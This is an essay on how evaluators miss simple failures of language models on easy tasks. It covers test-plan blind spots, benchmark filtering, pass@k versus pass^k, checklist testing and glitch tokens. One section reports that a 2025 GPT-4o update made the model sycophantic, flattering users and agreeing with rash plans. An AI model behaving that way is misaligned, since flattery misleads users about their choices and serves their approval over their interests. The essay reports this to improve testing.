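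In a second experiment, volunteers judged whether the models' answers were right. On easy questions, they reliably caught errors only in addition and anagrams, which are straightforward to check. So an evaluator can run an easy test and still miss the failure, especially if the answer reads well. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed that as tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers.

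Zhou and colleagues' results also provide the best objection to the claim that models do not follow the human order of difficulty. For nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as problems got harder for people. People's sense of what is hard predicted model failures well, but not well enough to identify a range of difficulty without errors. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) supports the same objection. It shows that a simple linear formula could recover human difficulty ratings from a model's internal activity, and that the signal grew stronger as training improved the model.

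The claim therefore needs to be weaker. Tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too, but models also fail some tasks that people find very easy. The argument still holds, because an evaluator who assumes models can do easy tasks will miss these failures. The rough match may even make them easier to miss, since it gives the evaluator good reason to trust human difficulty as a guide.

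GPT-4 is an old model now, and Zhou and colleagues tested neither models trained to reason at length before answering nor models that use tools. The evidence on newer models is patchier:

- In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of unreliable behaviour, including failures on easy questions, from models released in 2024, among them OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are anecdotes and give no error rate.
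- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles in which the answers must satisfy spelling constraints. Models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from studies in which models graded students' short answers. Questions that human markers graded consistently were not reliably the ones that models graded well. Agreement between markers is only a loose stand-in for difficulty, however.
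- *CogGym* (2026) compared people with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. In one task, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. Only two of eleven people thought so, but every model said yes on all ten tries, because 41 is odd. That answer is perfectly defensible, so the case shows a difference from people and not a failure.

*Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models now get nearly all elementary questions right, so an evaluator who tries a handful of easy tasks will probably see no errors. Exceptions remain, such as GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 after thousands of correct products. As models have improved, evaluators have had more reason to skip easy tests, because they have a better record of success to generalize from.

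### Why reading through the test plan is not enough

When an evaluator suspects a gap in a test plan, reading through it and asking what is missing may help less than one would hope, judging by experiments on fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a problem into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start.

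The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every hundred starting failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

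| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the removed branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures, and only about 6 of those moved to "other". The students spread the rest over the branches they could still see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

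The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Among them, about 41% of the missing share moved to "other", compared with 16% among students who saw the same shortened tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which understates this difference. Its size is uncertain, though, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

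In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree: they may fail to think of them, they may be unsure which causes belong under which branch, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be reasonable for a stranger looking at the diagram, but it would be a poor excuse for evaluators, who usually write their own lists. It might apply to someone reviewing another team's plan.

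Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of a fault tree into two made that branch seem more important. In the same way, a test plan that divides mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics may look thorough even if it omits counting.

### What an evaluator can do

The easiest remedy is to write down, before running each test, the probability that the model will pass. This turns a vague feeling that some tests are pointless into a claim that can be checked against the results. If an evaluator writes 99% beside each of 200 easy tests, the model should fail about two. Ten failures would be extremely unlikely if the 99% were right, and would be a good reason to test many more easy tasks. Dating the predictions also protects against hindsight bias.

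This only works if the evaluator runs some of the tests that seem certain to pass, because people are often wrong when they feel certain. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers judged which of two causes of death was more common, and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to 1, they were right 90% of the time. A twenty-minute lecture on probability and overconfidence helped only a little. An evaluator can therefore reserve part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for tests drawn at random from those marked as 99% or more likely to pass, rather than rely on better judgement.

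Extending the list of possible failures may also help. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported in 1988 that generating further causes reduced the fault-tree bias. But the exercise can backfire, as it did in the experiments published in 2000. Participants asked for more causes found the task harder, seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained, and gave "all other problems" a smaller share than participants asked for fewer. Only people who knew little about the subject were swayed by how easily causes came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

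An evaluator should therefore judge a brainstorming session by what it adds to the list, not by how hard it felt. If the last half hour produced five plausible new kinds of failure, the list was far from complete, even if everyone struggled to think of them. It also makes sense to split "everything else" into named headings, such as counting, spelling, and order and direction, because people give a category more weight when it is divided.

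The last remedy is to bring in someone who does not share the evaluator's assumptions. A primary school teacher, for example, knows which small steps children must master before they can multiply, and may never have seen the model write a physics simulation. None of these experiments tried this remedy, so the case for it rests on the inference that someone who has not seen the model succeed at hard tasks has less reason to assume it can do easy ones. An AI model is a more doubtful choice of outsider, because *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' judgments of which questions are difficult matched each other more closely than they matched the record of what students found difficult.

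The evaluator should ask any outsider for a list of tests before showing them the existing plan. Someone who reads the plan first may overlook what it leaves out, as the mechanics who saw the shortened tree did.

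## How benchmarks leave out easy questions

Even if someone thinks of an easy question, it may never reach a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. Benchmark builders drop questions that every model answers correctly, and they often accept new ones only if current models get them wrong. Evaluators average the results, and some count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in several tries. These practices make sense for comparing strong models, but they hide simple failures.

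### Dropping what every model passes

A question that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) cites saturation as the reason for building a harder benchmark, because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU.

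Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and all the leading models get the same 900 right. Dropping those 900 leaves the ranking unchanged and cuts the cost of running the benchmark by about nine-tenths. But those questions would also show if a later model got worse at something easy. A new version can lose an old ability, as KataGo did after a patch to fix its early passing.

### Keeping only what models fail

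Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions (3,000 in its first version) from nearly 1,000 experts. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam* reports that a question advanced only if five of the best models of late 2024 all failed it. Experts then refined the remaining questions, and a panel made the final choice. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, about 13,000 of 70,000 questions proved too hard for the models, so the filter removed roughly four out of five.

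The filter excluded a question if any of the five models answered it correctly. Simple failures often affect only one model, or occur only some of the time, so the filter can exclude questions that expose them. Qwen 2.5-32B's trouble with odd-length lists, for example, did not appear in Llama 3.1-70B. If five models each independently fail an easy question a quarter of the time, the chance that all five fail it on one attempt each is 0.25^5, or about one in a thousand. If all five models had miscounted a list of eleven words, that question would have passed the filter, but the expert reviewers would surely have rejected it.

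The filter also helps explain the low scores at launch. Every model that Phan and colleagues tested scored below 10%, but the organizers had already removed the questions that leading models could answer. Scores have risen a lot since. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) put the best at 38.3%. It attributes the gains to models getting better at the kinds of questions the exam contains, and warns against inferring too much about other tasks. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a later score of 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

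Some benchmarks explicitly exclude simple failures. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026. The organizers accepted a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly, a looser filter than the Last Exam's. Under their guidelines, models should also not fail a question just because they start from a trivially wrong assumption, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number π.

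This rule is reasonable for a test of research mathematics, because a model that misreads a question hasn't shown whether it could have solved it. But if a model can do research-level geometry and still reads π as 3.14159 when the question says it stands for a function, that is very close to a simple failure. A reader with school mathematics can see the mistake. Many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, so they were well placed to notice such mistakes. Under the guidelines, though, a contributor who found one had to reword or replace the question, which improved the mathematics benchmark but kept the mistake out of it.

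### What an average hides

In the counting test, Qwen 2.5-32B got every list of ten right and every list of fifteen wrong. Its average over all thirteen list lengths was 70%, which on its own would suggest a model that is mediocre at counting.

The effect is even smaller in a large benchmark. If ten of 1,000 questions involve counting and the model fails all ten, its score drops by one percentage point. For a model that scores around 90%, the random choice of 1,000 questions typically shifts the score by about as much. Publishing the lowest category score next to the average would help reveal such failures, provided each category has enough questions for a reliable score.

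### One success in several tries

A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Two measures summarize the results:

- pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries.
- pass^k is the share of tasks solved in every one of k tries.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical work, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents. Pass@k is often the right measure for code, because a programmer can run automatic checks on ten attempts and keep one that works. But it is a poor guide for someone who asks a question once and relies on the answer.

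If a model has probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

With four tries, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Chance of success on one try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

These figures are calculated as if every task were equally hard for the model. Suppose two models have the same single-try score of 90% over ten tasks. One has a 90% chance of solving each task, so its expected pass^4 is 66% and its pass@4 is almost 100%. The other always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth, so both measures are 90%.

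An evaluator can therefore raise the single-try success rate to the power k and compare the result with the measured pass^k. If the measured value is well above this prediction, the errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Those tasks are worth examining because they may belong to a failure region, and retrying will help less on them. Differences between tasks can only raise pass^k, because the average of several numbers' kth powers is never smaller than the kth power of their average. If the measured value is well below the prediction and chance can't explain it, this suggests that the attempts affected one another, as could happen if the model saw its earlier answers and tried to vary them.

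Successes on the Leipzig questions were far from independent. Stump and colleagues had three models attempt each question 20 times. The last column gives the share of questions each model would have solved at least once if its successes had fallen at random across all the questions.

| Model | Attempts that were correct | Questions solved at least once | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
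| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% | over 99.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44% | 96% |

All three models solved some questions repeatedly and never solved many of the others. But Claude Opus 4.7 got 19 of its 44 solved questions right in at most three of 20 attempts. Someone who read that Opus could solve 44% of the questions might be surprised to get a right answer only 15% of the time. The rate is low partly because 35% of its attempts produced no answer.

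Repeated attempts can also show whether a model keeps making the same mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning on patient records, separates cases where every attempt reaches the right verdict (pass^k) from those where every attempt reaches the same wrong one. In one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved each task in all three attempts or in none. An evaluator could learn almost as much from one run of that group as from three.

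Weaker models may need more runs. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark on causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k on yes-or-no tasks stayed close together over ten attempts. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two scores were far apart by k = 5, with pass@k approaching Astra's while pass^k kept falling. Reporting only pass@5 would have made the three models look much more alike than they were.

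### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers designed Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at elementary tasks. As far as they know, no earlier benchmark used both repeated attempts and close variants of a question to test models across basic text and image tasks.

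They built the exam in four steps:

1. They sorted the elementary mistakes they had collected from social media into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise.
2. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, adding material from public lists of failures and from elementary-level exams. Many prompts turned out to mix several skills, so the team divided the areas into 23 narrower abilities.
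3. They wrote new seed prompts, each aimed at one ability. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This produced 321 seeds.
4. They turned 136 of the seeds into families of four prompts, for 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities.

One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

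The main measure is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Because the researchers sampled each prompt six times, the published scores probably average over every possible set of four attempts. By that method, a prompt with five correct answers out of six has a pass^4 of one third, because only five of the 15 possible sets exclude the wrong answer.

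Family pass@4 is more lenient than family pass^4. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, and across 18 models it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The five best models, nearly perfect on a single try, all reached 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

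The size of the gap is easy to misread, because requiring 16 right answers in a row lowers any score. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were random, it would have got all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in perhaps ten of the 136 families. This is better for users than random errors would be, and also for an evaluator, who can read through ten families in an afternoon.

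People might not pass this test either. Four human raters checked the seeds, and each seed in the final set had at least three right answers. Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' score on the whole exam. A person with that accuracy who slipped at random would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time. Real people's slips are probably less random, but the raters' score shows that people can make careless mistakes even on easy questions.

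Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. The exam has more prompts with images (316) than text-only prompts (228), but even allowing for this, a model was at least about twice as likely to go wrong on a prompt with an image. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so a longer reasoning setting may not fix these failures.

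The researchers kept only seed prompts that some model had already failed, so the exam's error rates are almost certainly higher than those for easy questions in general. But their filter was much less strict than the Last Exam's. If each of the five models fails a question a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 99.7%, whereas the Last Exam's rule would keep such a question only once in a thousand.

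The choice of those five models introduced a less obvious bias. Two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so failures typical of Google and Anthropic models had more chances to get into the exam. This may have helped OpenAI's models take the top two places on a single try. The exam also leaves out any question that all five models answered correctly, even if a newer model fails it.

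Some abilities also have very few questions. The exam has thirteen families on following constraints but only two on cause and effect, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a model handles cause and effect. The researchers publish only 112 of the prompts to make it harder to train on the answers. They have launched a public contest for new questions that models still fail.

### A known failure with no launch test

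On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests used to approve the launch tracked it. The results of those tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it.

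A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

The numbers couldn't show whether the testers were right to be uneasy, because none of them measured what bothered the testers. Users may even have liked the update because it was sycophantic, since people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Anyone could have written a test for sycophancy by describing a plainly foolish plan and checking whether the model praised it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests, and would block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

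### The case for hard benchmarks

People who build hard benchmarks can fairly reply that they are not trying to measure how well models answer easy questions. Phan and colleagues claim only that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on academic questions with definite answers. A mathematician choosing a model to help with research will learn much more from the Leipzig questions than from pictures of coffee mugs. The benchmark's builders are not to blame if a reader takes a high score to mean that the model can also do easy things.

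Easy tests also reveal little when models are likely to pass, and someone still has to write each question and check that it has one clear answer. The First Exam used a pilot set, 321 seeds and a panel of raters to produce 136 families. The same effort could have gone into hard questions that separate the models more clearly.

This argument applies more to writing easy questions than to running them. Six attempts at every First Exam prompt come to 3,264 short answers per model, which is a small job for an automated test. Hard questions don't stay informative for long either. The best single-run result on the 100 Leipzig questions rose from 44 in May 2026 to 91 in September, although web search and code execution probably account for part of the rise.

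An evaluator can move questions that every model passes into a separate set, run that set on each new release, and leave it out of the ranking. The ranking still separates the models, and the evaluator can notice a lost ability before users do. This only works for easy questions that somebody has already written.

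## Listing basic abilities and testing each one

One way to get easy questions into a test plan is to start from the task. A model that sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative has to handle the word "not", cope with typing errors, and tell what a guest thinks now from what they used to think. An evaluator can list these basic abilities and test them in five steps:

1. List the abilities that the task depends on, however trivial they look.
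2. Cross the list with a few types of test, so that each ability has a row in a grid and each type of test has a column.
3. Write templates for each cell, meaning sentences with blanks in them.
4. Have a program fill the blanks to generate many cases.
5. Run every cell and record the result, even where a pass seems certain.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this procedure into a free tool called CheckList. They tried it on services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Their results justify the last step, because Google's service got 15% of the plainest opinions wrong, sentences like "I like this seat."

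### The grid

CheckList suggests ten abilities as rows, among them vocabulary, names, negation, the order of events, and working out who did what to whom. It has three columns:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of short questions with known answers, all aimed at one ability.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not change the answer, and checks that it does not. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines, Google's judgement of the tweet changed 20.8% of the time.
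- A directional test changes an input in a way that should push the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, but Google's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

The last two types are metamorphic tests, a software testing method that checks how outputs relate to each other. They need no answer key, so an evaluator can run them on thousands of real, unlabelled messages. However, they can miss consistent errors. For example, a model that calls every review positive would pass every invariance test.

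Here is the negation row for the three services, as tested in November 2019:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% wrong | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

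These services are long out of date, but the comparison with ordinary benchmarks is still useful. Two research models in the same study, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation but failed many of these tests. A sentence in a film review can contain "not" and still be easy to classify from its other words.

### Filling in one row

Suppose an evaluator is filling in the negation row for a current chat model that sorts hotel reviews. Three cells might look like this:

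| Test type | What the program generates | Expected result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I [don't / can't say I / no longer] [love / like / enjoy / recommend] the [room, breakfast and 18 other nouns]." | Negative | 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 |
| Invariance | The 80 sentences with "don't", rewritten with "do not" | Same label as before | 80 |
| Directional | 300 real reviews with "I would not stay here again." added at the end | Label no more positive than before | 300 |

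The row has 620 cases and takes 920 runs, because each real review has to run both with and without the added sentence.

The evaluator should then sort the errors by what went into each blank. Suppose the model gets 70 of the 240 sentences wrong, and 68 of those contain "can't say I". The model then fails on 68 of the 80 sentences with that phrase and on only 2 of the other 160, so the evaluator has found a failure region and knows roughly where it ends. From the overall failure rate of 29%, the evaluator might have inferred a general weakness with negation.

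### Whether the list helps people find more

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with people twice. First, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. During the session, the team thought up about 30 tests and had time to run about 20, which exposed many bugs it had not known about. The result is encouraging but not rigorous, since there was no comparison group and the researchers helped write the code.

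The second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group of six worked without guidance, another received the list of abilities, and another received the list and the template tool. These are the averages per person:

| Group | Tests written | Abilities tested | Cases per test | Bugs worth fixing |
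|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 3.2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. People without it tested only four of the ten abilities between them. With templates, people produced about forty times as many cases per test but found only 0.7 more bugs each, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Participants rated how serious the bugs they found were, though a separate rater gave nearly the same totals. The list may also have suited this model unusually well, because its creators had already used it to find failures in the same model.

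### Questions with adjustable difficulty

A template varies the words in a question. A program can also vary the amount of work the question requires. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote generators for four families of task:

- counting words or letters in a paragraph, where the settings are the length of the paragraph and how many different words to count;
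- evaluating or negating a logical formula, where the main setting is how deeply the formula is nested;
- word problems about people giving each other apples, with more steps or more irrelevant sentences;
- planning a trip within a budget, with more cities to choose from and to visit.

The evaluator increases one setting at a time to find where the model starts to fail. With one word to count, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all did well. With six words to count in the longer paragraphs, o1 still scored 95% on pass@5, while GPT-4o scored 30% and Gemini scored zero. Even o1 fell below 40% on much longer paragraphs.

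Failures at the high settings are weak evidence of a simple failure. Malek and colleagues call the tasks easy but tedious, and a person counting six words in a very long text would also make mistakes. If each step goes right 99% of the time, all of a hundred steps go right only 37% of the time. The lowest setting at which a model fails is more informative, and Malek and colleagues suggest reporting the simplest problem a model struggles with alongside the hardest one it can solve.

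A generator can also contain mistakes. Malek and colleagues point out that a similar study by Shojaee and colleagues (2025) included some puzzles that had no solution, and may have ignored limits on how much a model can write. An evaluator should solve a few questions by hand at every setting before blaming the model.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues also made 97 "unpuzzles", each a well-known puzzle with a few words changed so that the answer is obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon.

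Every model did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | Famous puzzles correct | Unpuzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The models had often memorized the famous original. In 40 of its 97 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro got the unpuzzle wrong by giving almost exactly the solution to the original, and o1 did the same in 22 answers.

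To check this explanation, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. For example, chameleons that change colour became football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the rewritten questions, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. It was probably not the whole problem, because o1 rose only from 50% to 59%. The newest model, o3, was also an exception on this smaller set, getting 75% of the unpuzzles right and 73% of the originals.

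An invariance test would have missed this failure. A model that repeats a memorized answer whatever the wording looks stable when the answer should stay the same, and fails only when a small edit should change it. Evaluators therefore need both kinds of test for any question that is common on the web. They sometimes also need to check the reasoning behind a correct answer. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but its argument relied on the mathematics of the original puzzle and missed that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

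### A list of visual abilities

The same approach works for images if a program draws them, because the program then knows the answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test called ActiveVision. Its 17 tasks are derived from three things people do when they look carefully: scanning a whole scene, following a line, and comparing details in different places. The tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope and finding which two openings of a maze connect. For each question, a program draws the shapes, and an image generator then redraws them as a realistic photograph.

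The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 questions right, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. Their high scores suggest that the redrawing seldom invalidated the answer. More reasoning helped only a little, lifting GPT-5.5 from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost. Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5 then reached 50.6%, but no model using code solved any rope question.

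With only five questions per task, the total score is more reliable than the result for any one task. A model that can do a task 30% of the time would get all five questions wrong about one time in six.

The score on ActiveVision is far below the near-perfect scores that the best models get on Humanity's First Exam, which also contains many images. The two results come from different models, and the exams test different abilities. An evaluator who had only one of these exams would form a very different impression of how well models see, depending on which one it was.

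Zhang and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude Fable 5, and the gap may have narrowed since. But newer models still make some visual mistakes consistently. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts. Elorian picked its examples to show failures, so they don't show how often the models fail. One example is also debatable, because it marks "the lower-left side" of a painting as wrong where the expected answer is "the bottom edge".

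### Testing every case

Someone still has to think of each template and choose the words that go into it. When an ability has few enough cases, an evaluator can test all of them instead of choosing words.

Sato does this in order of size. Let Tₙ be the set of all questions of size n or smaller, and C the set that the model answers correctly. The zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which the model makes no mistakes:

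horizon = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

To find it, a program works up from size 1 until the model gets a question wrong. These are the horizons for GPT-5.2:

| Task | How Sato measures size | Horizon | Smallest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | The larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 |
| Is the number of ones even or odd? | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 |
| Do the parentheses match? | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 |
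| Fewest colours for a graph | Number of points | 4 | A graph of 5 points |

In the last task, a graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and points joined by a line must have different colours. GPT-5.2's answer was that one graph with five points and four lines needed three colours, but two are enough.

Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both get 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller model makes its first mistake at 34 × 29, while the larger one makes none up to 42 × 42. The horizon is also fragile, since a single mistake at a small size lowers it.

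A horizon also applies to only one wording of the question, so it isn't a guarantee. Sato asked Qwen2.5-14B for products in five slightly different ways, got horizons between 26 and 43, and advises using the lowest of several. The prompts also told the models to give only the answer, so they had to do the arithmetic without a calculator or written working, either of which would often prevent these failures. But a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often got the parentheses wrong.

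The main limit is the number of cases. There are 2,046 strings of parentheses with ten characters or fewer, and about two million with twenty or fewer. Small models are quick to test on a single machine. With some shortcuts, Sato checked all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 on Qwen2.5-7B in about eleven seconds.

### Words that models could not repeat

A language model's vocabulary is also small enough for a program to test completely. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the model receives as text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

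Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found by accident that GPT-3 could not handle some tokens. They were grouping tokens by the numbers that represent them inside the model, and the same strange strings kept turning up near the centres of the groups. A web search explained nothing, so they asked ChatGPT about one of the strings, " SolidGoldMagikarp", and got a bewildering reply. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

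Rumbelow and Watkins had been relying on luck, but they then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It got a few thousand wrong. They sent those to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and it also failed to repeat 374 of them. Of these, 241 were harmless fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". They called the other 133 truly weird.

Many of the strings were scraps of web code or the names of Reddit users. Some of those users belonged to a forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. Their names were probably common in the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text it used to train the models, so the names became tokens that the models had little training on.

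A child could check whether a model has repeated a word. Yet models' failure to repeat certain strings went undiscovered for about two and a half years after GPT-3's release. A complete test would have exposed it without anyone suspecting a particular string.

ChatGPT stopped showing the problem within days of the report, but the next vocabulary, used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had bad tokens too. In *SmartyHeaderCode*, Adam Yedidia searched 2,000 of its tokens and found some, along with many false alarms. Martin Fell searched further in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL". That token is part of the username of the counting forum's most active member.

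Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data leave a recognizable trace in its weights. Their program ranks the whole vocabulary by this trace, then prompts the model with only the highest-ranked tokens. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was bad. On the open model OLMo, prompting with the top 2% of candidates found over 90% of the 191 bad tokens. The first discovery took luck, but anyone with access to a new model's weights can now repeat the search before release.

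### How a list can miss failures

The list will leave out abilities its author didn't think of. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) sorts failures of common sense into 20 types, with questions such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Tang drew the types from earlier studies, online collections of AI mistakes and some exploratory testing. This is a sensible start, but a list built mostly from reported failures will mostly cover what people have already noticed. The Microsoft team also proposed abilities that were missing from CheckList, such as handling a whole paragraph as well as a sentence.

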